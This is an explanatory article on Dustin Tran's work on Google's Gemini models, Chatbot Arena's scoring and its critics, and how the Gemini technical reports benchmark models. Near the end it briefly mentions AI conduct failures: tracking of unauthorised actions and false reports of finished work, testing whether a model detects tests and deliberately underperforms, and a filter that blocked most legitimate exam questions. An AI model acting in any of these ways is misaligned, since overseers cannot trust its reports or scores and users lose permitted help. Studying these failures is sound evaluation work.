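# Dustin Tran's work on Google's Gemini models and public comments on how they are evaluated

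## Who is Dustin Tran, and what did Tran do on Gemini?

Dustin Tran is a machine-learning researcher who worked on Google's Gemini models, from when the company's chatbot was still called Bard until Gemini 2.5 in 2025. They then moved to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and since June 2026 have worked at Elorian AI, a start-up that builds models for understanding images. Much of Tran's work at Google and xAI was in post-training, which uses examples, human preferences and reinforcement learning to turn a text-predicting model into an assistant. Most of the public information about their part in Gemini comes from Tran. Google has confirmed some of it in print, most importantly that Tran co-led evaluation for the chatbot version of the first Gemini model.

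### Career

On their homepage, as of February 2026, Tran traces their career back to a doctorate at Columbia University under David Blei and Andrew Gelman. Both advisers work on Bayesian statistics, which uses probabilities to express uncertainty about a quantity, and Tran's early papers are mostly in that field. One introduced Edward (2016), a software library for building probabilistic models and checking them against data.

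In 2018 Tran co-wrote papers on Mesh-TensorFlow, software for dividing one very large model among many processors, and on the Image Transformer, an image model built on the architecture that most language models now use. Many of Tran's papers from 2019 onwards deal with uncertainty, including whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Tran groups their best-known work before Gemini under infrastructure, modelling and evaluation, so they already counted evaluation as a speciality when the Gemini work began. Their last title at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was senior staff research scientist.

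Tran left Google for xAI in 2025. By August of that year, xAI had hired at least 40 former Google employees, including at least 19 researchers and engineers who joined in 2025, according to a count by Theo Wayt of The Information. Tran writes that they led xAI's post-training team and served as "model captain" for Grok 4.1, a 2025 version of the company's Grok model.

The move to Elorian AI followed on 17 June 2026. Elorian had come out of secrecy two months earlier with $55 million in funding and a valuation of $300 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026). Its co-founder Andrew Dai, another former Google DeepMind researcher, holds that the big laboratories' models make sense of images about as well as a three-year-old child. Dai and Tran had worked together before. They share authorship of papers from 2020 and 2021, and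 Google's Gemini Team lists Dai as a co-lead for data in *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first generation of models. (A technical report is the document in which a company describes a model and its test results.)

### Where post-training fits

Gemini is both a family of AI models and the chatbot Google runs on them. The models accept text, images, audio and video. Google released the first generation in three sizes, from Ultra, for the hardest tasks, down to Nano, which runs on a phone or similar device. Gemini 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 followed.

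Building such a model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of material. Its internal numbers are adjusted a little after each error. For the first Gemini, the material was web documents, books, code, images, audio and video. The Gemini team chose the proportions by experimenting on smaller models, and towards the end of training it raised the share of data from the domains it cared about most.

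A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a quiz question, it may answer it or write four more, because web pages often list questions that way. Post-training addresses this problem, and in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) the Gemini Team divides it into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good responses to instructions. In reward modelling, people compare answers, and a separate model learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the main model writes answers, receives a score for each based on that prediction, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. Some answers can be scored without human preferences, because a computer can check a sum or run a program to see whether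 it works.

This process can produce more than one variant of the same pretrained model. For the first generation, the Gemini Team made a chat variant for Google's own assistant and another for outside developers. Tran's credit concerns the chat variant.

Tran describes their share of post-training as "evals, data, recipes". The data are the example conversations, the recorded preferences and the demonstrations of how to use tools such as a search engine. A recipe specifies which examples to use and in what proportion, how long each stage runs, and what earns a reward. Evals, short for evaluations, are the tests that engineers run on candidate versions of a model to see whether a change helped. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known benchmark from the period, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects.

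Benchmarks suit questions that have an answer key. Requests such as "write a polite letter to my landlord" have none, so a developer needs human judges or another model to grade the responses. The choice of tests also shapes how a model is developed. The *Gemini 2.5* team says it made its internal tests of long documents harder to steer its research, then went "hill-climbing" on selected tasks, which means repeatedly changing the model and keeping whatever raises the score. Anyone who helps choose the tests therefore has some influence over what the model becomes good at, but no public document shows how Tran in particular used such influence.

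### Tran's account of the role

Tran claims to be best known as "the co-creator of Gemini-0801, Google's first #1 on LMSYS". Gemini-0801 was an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google released on 1 August 2024. LMSYS was the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. Tran adds that they developed "the many models after".

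Tran also writes that they worked on the fundamentals of post-training and reasoning, including capabilities such as code and instruction-following, to bring models to release, and names Bard, Gemini 1, Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. "Reasoning" here means spending extra computation on a problem before replying, which the later "thinking" models learned to do through reinforcement learning. Earlier Gemini models began their answer at once. Tran also says that they led the writing of Gemini technical reports.

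Some of these claims are easier for an outsider to check than others. Leading a report is a specific task, and Google thanks people for it by name, but "co-creator" has no agreed meaning. Tianle Li, a researcher at xAI, claims to be a co-creator of Grok 4.1 and to have led its reinforcement-learning training and the studies behind its recipe. Tran claims to have been the captain of the same model. Both accounts can be true, because a team can have a captain and several creators, but readers would get a different idea of who made Grok 4.1 depending on which page they read. Tran's claim to have co-created Gemini-0801 calls for the same caution, because other people made it too, and Tran's homepage doesn't name them or say how the work was divided.

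### What the contributor lists confirm

Google's fullest statement about Tran is the entry "Dustin Tran, Co-Lead, Gemini App Eval", under "Gemini App Leads" in the contributor list of *Gemini*. The Gemini Team defines a lead as someone responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, a core contributor as someone who had significant impact throughout, and a contributor as someone who took part for some of the time. Tran therefore held the most senior of these three roles and shared responsibility for evaluating the chat variant. The Gemini app was formerly known as Bard, which fits Tran's statement that their work goes back to Bard, although the list covers only the Gemini models.

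The neighbouring entries show the limits of that responsibility. Angeliki Lazaridou and Orhan Firat co-led evaluation for Gemini as a whole, which is listed under a separate heading. Within the app, Sumit Bagri shared Tran's area as a technical programme manager. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Jeremiah Liu, who had both written papers on uncertainty with Tran, co-led the app's "AutoEval", presumably the automatic grading of answers. Three other people co-led the app's fine-tuning. Slav Petrov had overall responsibility for the technical direction of post-training.

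For the first generation of Gemini, Google confirms a narrower role than "post-training & reasoning fundamentals" might suggest. Tran's title was in evaluation, while Manaal Faruqui's title included instruction-following and Siddharth Gopal's included coding. This is consistent with Tran's homepage, where Tran says only that they worked on those capabilities over five generations of models. Jobs can change in two years, and someone who runs evaluations for a chatbot works every day with the people who train it.

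Google also supports the claim about writing, at least for this report. In the acknowledgements, the Gemini Team thanks nine people for leading its preparation, including Tran, Aakanksha Chowdhery and Jack Rae. Tran therefore helped shape how Google presented the first Gemini to the public, as well as how it tested the chatbot. The homepage mentions technical reports in the plural and does not say that others shared the lead.

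Tran's publication list includes the technical report for Gemini 1.5, the generation to which the experimental version Gemini-0801 belongs, and gives its author only as "Gemini team". The listing is evidence that Tran took part in the work, but the collective byline can't confirm a particular role, let alone that Tran co-created Gemini-0801.

*Gemini 2.5* formats its list differently, naming Tran without a title among well over a thousand others under the single word "Contributors". The missing title does not indicate a demotion, and it neither supports nor undermines Tran's account, because the list also omits titles for Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis. Dean, whose name comes right after Tran's, was one of two overall technical leads Google named in the first report. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was formerly a "program lead" on the same project. Eric Chu, a staff research scientist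 at Google DeepMind who describes leading efforts in reinforcement learning, coding and synthetic data (training examples that a model has written) across the Gemini generations, is also listed without a title.

### Why a list cannot show who decided what

Even the more informative 2023 list has limits. The Gemini Team states that contributions within each role were equal and that it listed names in random order, so a person's position carries no information. Role titles describe areas of responsibility over the whole project, so they don't show who proposed a given test, who argued for dropping one, or who decided that a model was ready for release.

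The later report covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash as well as the older 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite, and a contributor may have worked on all four or only one. Experimental versions such as Gemini-0801 also appear and disappear between reports, so a name on a report about the whole family is weak evidence that the person worked on any single version.

In its account of post-training, *Gemini 2.5* attributes the models' improvement to better data, more computing power for reinforcement learning and changes to the algorithms. But it also reports that changes to the architecture helped and that the new models were considerably stronger straight out of pretraining. Tran names code among the capabilities they worked on. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 30.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2%. The team attributes its progress on code to a larger and more varied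 supply of code in pretraining, to new training techniques and engineering tasks in post-training, and to better measures of coding ability. Tran's description of their own work would fit the last two. Google has not said how many of the 44 points came from either, let alone from one person's share of that work.

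## What has Tran said about leaderboards, and what does first place on Chatbot Arena show?

Tran presents high rankings on Chatbot Arena as main achievements of their work, first with Gemini-0801 at Google and then with Grok 4.1 at xAI. Both models reached first place in the site's overall ranking, which means that users who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them chose these models slightly more often than their closest rivals. First place does not show that a model is more accurate or better at every kind of task, and a company can improve its chances of reaching it by testing many versions in private. Tran does not appear to have commented publicly on criticism of the Arena, flaws in benchmarks or AI safety.

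### Tran's statements

Tran's most detailed remarks on rankings came at the launch of Grok 4.1 in November 2025, about three months after they left Google. In a post on X, Tran wrote that a team of a dozen had rebuilt xAI's reinforcement learning. The new method used users' preferences in real conversations and reward models that reason about an answer before grading it. Tran was proudest of the version that replies without reasoning first. Its output fell from about 2,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 850. Tran pointed out that it still ranked second on the Arena and said it beat every model that relied on reasoning, though xAI's own reasoning version of Grok 4.1 ranked first.

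Tran also praised the model for reasons other than its rank. After using it daily for a few weeks, they found that it "just feels a lot better", with less formulaic use of headers and emojis and fewer unnecessary guardrails. They ended the post by telling another user, "Taking back #1 :-)".

The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 1483 and the faster one 1465, according to TestingCatalog's *xAI launches Grok 4.1 across Grok and X apps*, and xAI led the next company by 31 points. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates Grok 4.1's addition to 17 November and that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate* described Grok 4.1's launch as an apparent attempt to draw some attention away from Google.

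Tran's later descriptions of the result differ. An undated recruiting post gives xAI's position as "#2-3", which would fit the period after Gemini 3 Pro arrived. On the homepage, as of February 2026, Tran gives the peak, as is usual in a CV, writing that "we climbed from nothing to #1 & #2 LMArena" in a few months. "From nothing" may describe the new team, but it does not fit the company, whose Grok 3 had reached the top in March 2025, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

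By Tran's account, the training recipe rewarded answers that users preferred, which is also what the Arena measures. A high rank is therefore good evidence that the training did what the team intended. It is weaker evidence about qualities that users can't easily judge, such as whether an unfamiliar fact is right. xAI says in its announcement that it also focused on reducing factual errors in answers to requests for information.

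### How the Arena turns votes into scores

Users of the Arena type their own requests and, in each blind comparison, pick the better answer or declare a tie. In their slides, *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure of a model. The site began as a university project. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors now judge billions of dollars of spending by its scores.

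Simply averaging each model's wins would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. The Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each model gets a positive number, π, for its strength, and the chance that A beats B is π_A / (π_A + π_B). A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Putting those strengths on a logarithmic scale gives the Arena score, and the formula becomes:

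P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B)/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time. A model three times as strong as another should win 75% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every score would not change the predictions.

Singh and colleagues detail the assumptions behind the method. The comparisons must be a fair sample, and every model must be linked to every other through a chain of opponents. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must also be better than C. This last assumption can fail for real models, because one may write better letters and another better code.

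### Gemini-0801's first place

LMSYS based its August 2024 result for Gemini-0801 on more than 12,000 votes. The model scored 1300, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1286 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1271. By the formula, Gemini-0801 should beat GPT-4o about 52% of the time with its 14-point lead, and Claude about 54% of the time with its 29-point lead. Its reported win rates in direct matchups were higher, at 54% against GPT-4o and 59% against Claude.

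The two sets of figures differ because a head-to-head rate uses only the votes between two models, while a score is fitted to the results against every opponent. A 59% win rate would by itself imply a gap of about 63 points. If Gemini-0801 did unusually well against Claude but less well against others, the fitted gap would be smaller. Ties can add to the difference, because a rate that leaves them out lies further from 50% than one that counts each tie as half a win.

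Chance could also have affected the head-to-head rate, because the 12,000 votes covered many opponents. If 500 of them had been between Gemini-0801 and GPT-4o, the rate could easily have been four percentage points too high or too low. Chance would normally move the overall score, which used all 12,000 votes, by only six or seven points either way, so Gemini-0801's lead over GPT-4o was probably more than luck.

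The lead was still narrow, at about 52 wins in every 100 matchups. Rivals also remained ahead in coding and on hard prompts, which LMSYS ranked separately. The overall score depends on the mix of requests users send, so a model can lead overall without leading in those categories. In the slides by Chiang and colleagues, coding accounts for 19% of 1.5 million votes. Tran's phrase "Google's first #1 on LMSYS" is accurate for the overall list, but the result doesn't support a broader claim.

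### Formatting and style control

Users may also vote for an answer because of how it looks. A long reply with headings and bulleted lists can seem more thorough than a short paragraph with the same information. The Arena's leads, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, discuss style control, their correction for this, in the Latent Space podcast interview *In the Arena*.

Style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry fit for differences in length and formatting between the two answers. The fit estimates how much each difference sways voters, and the model's score excludes those effects. Suppose a model wins 55% of its votes but writes much longer answers than its opponents. If the extra length alone would usually win 55% of votes, style control would rate the model no higher than its opponents.

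Google's Gemini-Exp-1114, an experimental model from November 2024, rose to share first place with GPT-4o but lost the lead once the Arena adjusted for formatting, according to *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings*. The public record does not connect Tran to this version, although they say they developed "the many models after" Gemini-0801. Tran later complained about models using headers and emojis, a similar habit, but did not link this to Arena scores.

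The adjusted ranking is imperfect too. A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes something useful that a shorter one lacks, and correcting for length can remove part of that advantage. The correction also leaves in other influences, such as a flattering tone. In August 2025 the Arena found that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it returned the search ranking to the unadjusted method while it studied them.

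### Private testing and unequal data

In April 2025 Meta ranked high on Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 that was not the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and changed its rules.

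*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared later that month, made a broader criticism. It examined 2 million contests involving 243 models and argued that the Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Its authors work at Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models on the Arena, and at several universities and research institutes.

Their central objection is that a company could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and release only the highest-scoring one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google, most of them Gemini models, between January and March 2025. Tran was still at Google then, but there is no public record of who chose the versions or how. The count starts five months after Gemini-0801, so it provides no evidence about that model.

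Singh and colleagues have only a circumstantial argument about late 2024. Gemini-Exp-1114 took first place on 14 November, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and another Gemini version regained the lead a day later. They consider it unlikely that a company could top the list twice in a week without testing several versions at once. That is plausible, but testing several versions wouldn't by itself show that Google hid bad scores.

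Choosing the best of several scores creates a bias even if all versions are equally good, because luck raises some scores and lowers others, and the highest is usually a lucky one. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's small Aya-Vision-8B model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

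The Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but the objection still stands because a company can benefit from that noise if it can enter two copies and publish the higher score, instead of having to publish whichever score it gets.

The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the advantage. In the main text of their revised paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulation in which testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 versions, so the figure is uncertain. The Arena objected that the result depends on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the versions would vary. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

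Much of this disagreement comes from combining two effects, luck and real differences between versions. New votes remove the part of a high score that came from luck, but a version that suits Arena voters will keep winning. The Arena considers finding that version a benefit of testing, since a good benchmark should help developers identify their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the winning version may be best only at pleasing Arena users. Even the Arena's smaller estimate of 11 points matters at the top of the list, where it was most of the gap between Gemini-0801 and GPT-4o.

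Private tests also give a company data, because its models receive the requests that users type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. The Arena complained that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama, and said the correct share was 40.9%. In the revised paper, fully open-source models are a separate category with 8.9%, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%, close to the Arena's figure.

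Old requests can help a developer prepare for new ones. In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a medium-sized language model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

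| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the exam benchmark, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on the Arena without making it better in general. The Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena data. MMLU is also a narrow check because it tests exam knowledge, not conversation quality. The experiment makes overfitting plausible but doesn't measure how much it has affected any Gemini score.

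The paper's last objection concerns retired models. It reports that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score reflects the requests users made while it was active, and the mix of requests changes over time. Requests in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through, as the tasks changed, altered the ranking of the other three.

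The Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use private tests, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Google DeepMind disputed some of the paper's numbers, according to Particle News' *LM Arena defends Chatbot Arena benchmark amid transparency concerns*. But the Arena accepted some of the criticism and promised to mark retired models and to label scores based on votes cast before a model's release.

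### The Arena in late 2026

The Arena kept the second promise in September 2025, when it introduced a "preliminary" label. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the label applies to any model tested anonymously before its release and stays until enough new votes arrive. This goes further than the original plan, which covered only companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and has published the code that computes the ranking.

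The Arena did not adopt the two strictest proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private score and to limit private versions to about three at a time. Developers can still test several versions, subject to the site's capacity, and withdraw any of them before release. The Arena still shares conversations from these tests with the developers. The new rules therefore deal with lucky scores better than with models that developers have tuned to Arena users.

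The site now also measures more than votes on single answers. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, follows models through longer tasks and records signals such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports of finished work. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference rankings measure how persuasive typical users find answers, not how models perform in long, consequential tasks. The additions partly address this criticism, but it still applies to the text ranking, where Gemini-0801 and Grok 4.1 came first. However, the argument relies on findings by Singh and colleagues, who studied selection and access to data and did not test persuasion.

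*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. The Arena can use this money to improve its methods, but the service also gives it a commercial interest in good relations with developers.

The margins at the top have become very small. In early September 2026 the top three models, all from Anthropic, scored 1507, 1505 and 1504, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings. By the Arena's formula, the first would beat the third in 50.4% of contests. Google's best new entry, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was eighth with a preliminary score of 1494. The twentieth-placed model scored 1482, one point less than Grok 4.1 had when it came first ten months earlier.

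## How do the Gemini technical reports test the models?

The Gemini reports test the models mainly with benchmarks, and some of the most prominent scores depend on how Google asked the questions. In the best-known result from *Gemini*, the first report, Gemini Ultra scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4 under one method and lower under two others. By 2025 the Gemini Team had adopted stricter rules for testing its own models, but it took most rivals' scores from the companies that made them. Tran helped lead the writing of the first report, but the Gemini Team as a whole was responsible for choosing the tests.

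### The MMLU score

Each question in MMLU, the exam benchmark, has four possible answers. The usual procedure is to show the model five solved questions and then take its one answer to a new question. For its headline figure the Gemini Team used a more elaborate method, known as uncertainty-routed chain of thought. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The method has four steps:

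1. The model answers the same question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. It chooses its words partly at random, so the answers can differ.
2. A program counts the answers and finds the most common one.
3. If that answer's share of the 32 is above a threshold, it becomes the model's final answer.
4. Otherwise the program ignores all 32 and uses the answer the model rates most likely when it replies without any written reasoning.

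The team set the threshold using separate validation questions. With a threshold of 60%, for example, the final answer would be B if 24 of the 32 attempts (75%) chose B. If only 14 (44%) did, the program would use the immediate answer, which might be C.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 attempts, most common answer | 85.0% | 87.3% |
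| 32 attempts with uncertainty routing | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Sampling 32 answers was therefore not enough to put Ultra ahead of GPT-4. Adding the routing step put Ultra in front by raising its score five points, while GPT-4 gained nothing from it. Routing differs from a simple vote only on questions where the attempts disagree, so Ultra's gain, about 700 more correct answers on a test of 14,042 questions, must have come from those. When Ultra's attempts were split, its immediate answer was evidently correct more often than the narrow winner of the vote.

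The Gemini Team disclosed all this. The report's main results table gives both the five-example and 32-attempt scores, and an appendix compares routing with a simple vote. But the abstract doesn't mention the method when it calls Ultra the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. The main text also compares Ultra's 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%, which GPT-4 scored using the simpler procedure.

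The claim that Ultra outperformed human experts is also uncertain. The benchmark's creators estimated expert performance at 89.8%, so Ultra passed it by about 34 questions. Chance alone could move a score on a test of this size by half a percentage point either way, which is twice Ultra's margin.

The team marks results from its post-trained model for developers. The MMLU result is unmarked, so it appears to describe a pretrained model, not the chatbot whose evaluation Tran co-led.

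### An independent test of Gemini Pro

Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, objected that Google had not released the models' answers or the exact details of its evaluations, which made the results hard to reproduce. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, also chose not to copy Google's repeated sampling, arguing that it adds a lot of cost and would be impractical in many situations.

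Ultra was not yet available to the public, so they could not check the disputed score. They tested the smaller Gemini Pro instead, mainly against GPT-3.5 Turbo, giving every model the same prompts. Pro came out slightly behind on all the English-language tasks. In Google's report it had been ahead of GPT-3.5 on the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Google's report: Pro / GPT-3.5 | Akter and colleagues: Pro / GPT-3.5 Turbo |
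|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 71.8% / 70% | 65.2% / 67.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75.0% / 66.6% | 67.5% / 71.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% / 57.1% | 76.4% / 78.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.7% / 48.1% | 59.8% / 74.4% |

Unequal methods explain part of the difference. On GSM8K, Google chose Pro's answers by a vote over 32 attempts but listed a GPT-3.5 score from an ordinary five-example prompt. Akter and colleagues also tested the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo current in December 2023, which may have been better at programming than the one in Google's table. Their MMLU scores were lower than the companies reported, which they attributed to prompt wording. Neither set of scores is definitive, but theirs is the better guide to which of the two models was ahead because they used the same prompts for every model.

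The researchers also looked for causes and found that Pro chose the last option, "D", far too often on MMLU, possibly because Google had trained it little on multiple-choice questions. Safety filters also affected its results. The researchers turned them off for the main results, but with the filters on, Pro responded to only 28% of the MMLU questions about human sexuality. In translation, Pro narrowly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, 53.3 to 52.4, on the requests it didn't block, but lost 21.7 to 40.0 when the researchers counted all requests.

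### Single attempts and rivals' scores

*Gemini 2.5* reports scores based on one attempt per question, without voting, unless a score is labelled otherwise. The Gemini Team ran the tests through the same service that outside developers use, at the default settings, and listed the exact model names. This makes the results on public benchmarks much easier to check than the 2023 results. On smaller benchmarks, the team averaged several runs to reduce the effect of luck.

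The single-attempt rule doesn't limit how much computation a model uses for each answer. Gemini 2.5 models reason before they reply, sometimes for tens of thousands of steps.

The Gemini team reported results for single and multiple attempts separately on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 59.6% of the problems with single attempts and 67.2% with multiple attempts. The team also published higher scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 72.5% and 79.4%, but warned that the companies had used different supporting software, which makes the scores hard to compare directly.

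The source of rivals' scores also changed. For the first report, the team measured many of GPT-4's scores itself in November 2023 and took others from publications. For Gemini 2.5, it mostly used rival companies' reported scores and filled gaps from public leaderboards. This protects Google from suspicion of testing competitors carelessly, but it also means that each company chose the test conditions for its own model. For audio and video, however, the team gave OpenAI's models the same prompts and inputs as Gemini.

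Google's reported scores can change between editions of a technical report. The 17 June 2025 edition gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 69.0% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, while another edition gives 74.2%.

### Long documents

The first Gemini models could take in about 32,000 tokens at once. To test whether the models used that full length, the Gemini Team put pairs of labels and values at the start of the input, added long filler text, and asked for the value that went with one label. Gemini Ultra got 98% right. This shows that the model can find a labeled value in a long text, which is much easier than understanding a long document.

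Gemini 1.5 raised the input limit to a million tokens, and the 2.5 report uses harder tests. In MRCR-V2, the model has to pick out the right passage among eight similar ones in a long text. On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 26.2%. At a million tokens, 2.5 Pro scored 16.4% and 1.5 Pro scored 12.1%, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.0%. A model that accepts a million tokens may therefore use them poorly, and the team deserves credit for publishing these results.

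The comparison with rivals is less reliable. OpenAI's o3 was less than a point behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the shorter texts. Claude Opus 4 scored only 16.1%, but it ran without its reasoning mode and refused some requests. The team also used MRCR-V2 for hill-climbing, which makes the scores weaker evidence of general progress.

### Test questions in the training data

A model can do well on a benchmark because it saw the questions during training. The Gemini Team searched for benchmark material in the training data and removed it before training the first models, then checked again afterwards. It still found problems and decided not to report results on some benchmarks, including the language test LAMBADA.

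The team also ran an experiment to show how easily a score can shift. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. Ultra scored 87.8% on it, compared with GPT-4's 95.3%. After a hundred extra training steps on website extracts that matched HellaSwag's training questions, Ultra scored 96.0% on a version of the test with one solved example, where GPT-4 scored 92.3%.

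One remedy for leaked answers is to use new questions. On HumanEval, which is public, Ultra beat GPT-4 by 74.4% to 67.0%. On Natural2Code, a similar test that Google wrote without using web sources, Ultra led by only 74.9% to 73.9%. Leaked answers could explain Ultra's larger lead on HumanEval, but so could an outdated score for GPT-4. The 67.0% was a published figure, while Google measured the 73.9% itself in November 2023. A month later, Akter and colleagues measured 76.8% on HumanEval for the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which makes the second explanation more likely.

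For Gemini 1.5, the team removed training text that shared runs of words with test questions. This method misses reworded questions, so for Gemini 2.5 the team added checks that compare meaning and checks by AI models. It also kept reporting results on HiddenMath, a set of mathematics problems that Google does not publish. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5% on the hard version, up from 44.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Outsiders cannot inspect the problems, but leaks from the public web would hardly explain such a large gain. The gain on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, was larger, from 17.5% to 88.0%. The competition took place in February 2025, just after the model's pretraining data ended.

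### Factual accuracy, user votes and safety

Longer replies can't be graded against an answer key, so for the first report people checked the factual claims in responses from Gemini Pro's developer version. Post-training aimed at accuracy cut the rate of inaccurate responses from 6.7% to 3.8%. The team also tested requests the model could not properly answer, such as questions based on a false premise. The model never acknowledged the problem before this training, but did so 69% of the time afterwards.

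The Gemini 2.5 report cites Arena scores as evidence that changes to post-training worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it should win about 67% of head-to-head comparisons between the two. The report describes both Pro and Flash as gaining more than 120 points, but gives Flash's gain as 111. Pretraining had also changed, so the gains don't isolate the effect of post-training.

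In the first report, the Gemini Team describes a safety process that begins with assessing a model's likely impact and writing policies for its behaviour, followed by testing and measures to reduce harm before release. By 2025 the team also treated excessive caution as a fault, and it reports that the 2.5 models are better at giving safe responses without obstructing important uses or lecturing people. A filter that blocks most exam questions about human sexuality would fail by that standard, even if it stopped every harmful answer.

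### Google's tests in 2026

Since Tran's departure, Google has put more emphasis on practical work and outside testing. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that Google cited its new flagship model's first place on the Vals Index, which covers fields such as finance and law. Google also said that its engineers using the model submitted over 35% more code through AI agents and had to reverse nearly a third fewer changes. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) rated the model level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though it used more than twice as many tokens per task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers misuse, loss of control and independent testing, including whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) also announced a pilot in which it cannot see an outside evaluator's questions,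 which makes leaks less likely. The old doubts about benchmarks remain, however. 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, an account of Bloomberg's reporting, says some Google employees found Gemini 4 weaker at real coding than its scores suggested. Google called this inaccurate, and another employee said colleagues broadly agreed that the model was among the best.

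## How does the Gemini work relate to Tran's earlier research on reliability?

Tran also worked on evaluation before Gemini, studying whether a model's confidence is a good guide to when it is right, which Chatbot Arena votes do not measure. Papers that Tran co-wrote between 2019 and 2022 examined how to measure this and how well models cope with unfamiliar inputs. Tran does not appear to have explained publicly how that research influenced their work on Gemini. The difference between the two kinds of measurement suggests that a model can rise in the rankings without becoming more reliable by the standards of those papers.

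### Calibration

Tran and Nado's 2021 slides, *Reliable Deep Learning with Edward2 & Uncertainty Baselines*, give their Google team's mission as developing models that "know what they don't know". Calibration is one test of this. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

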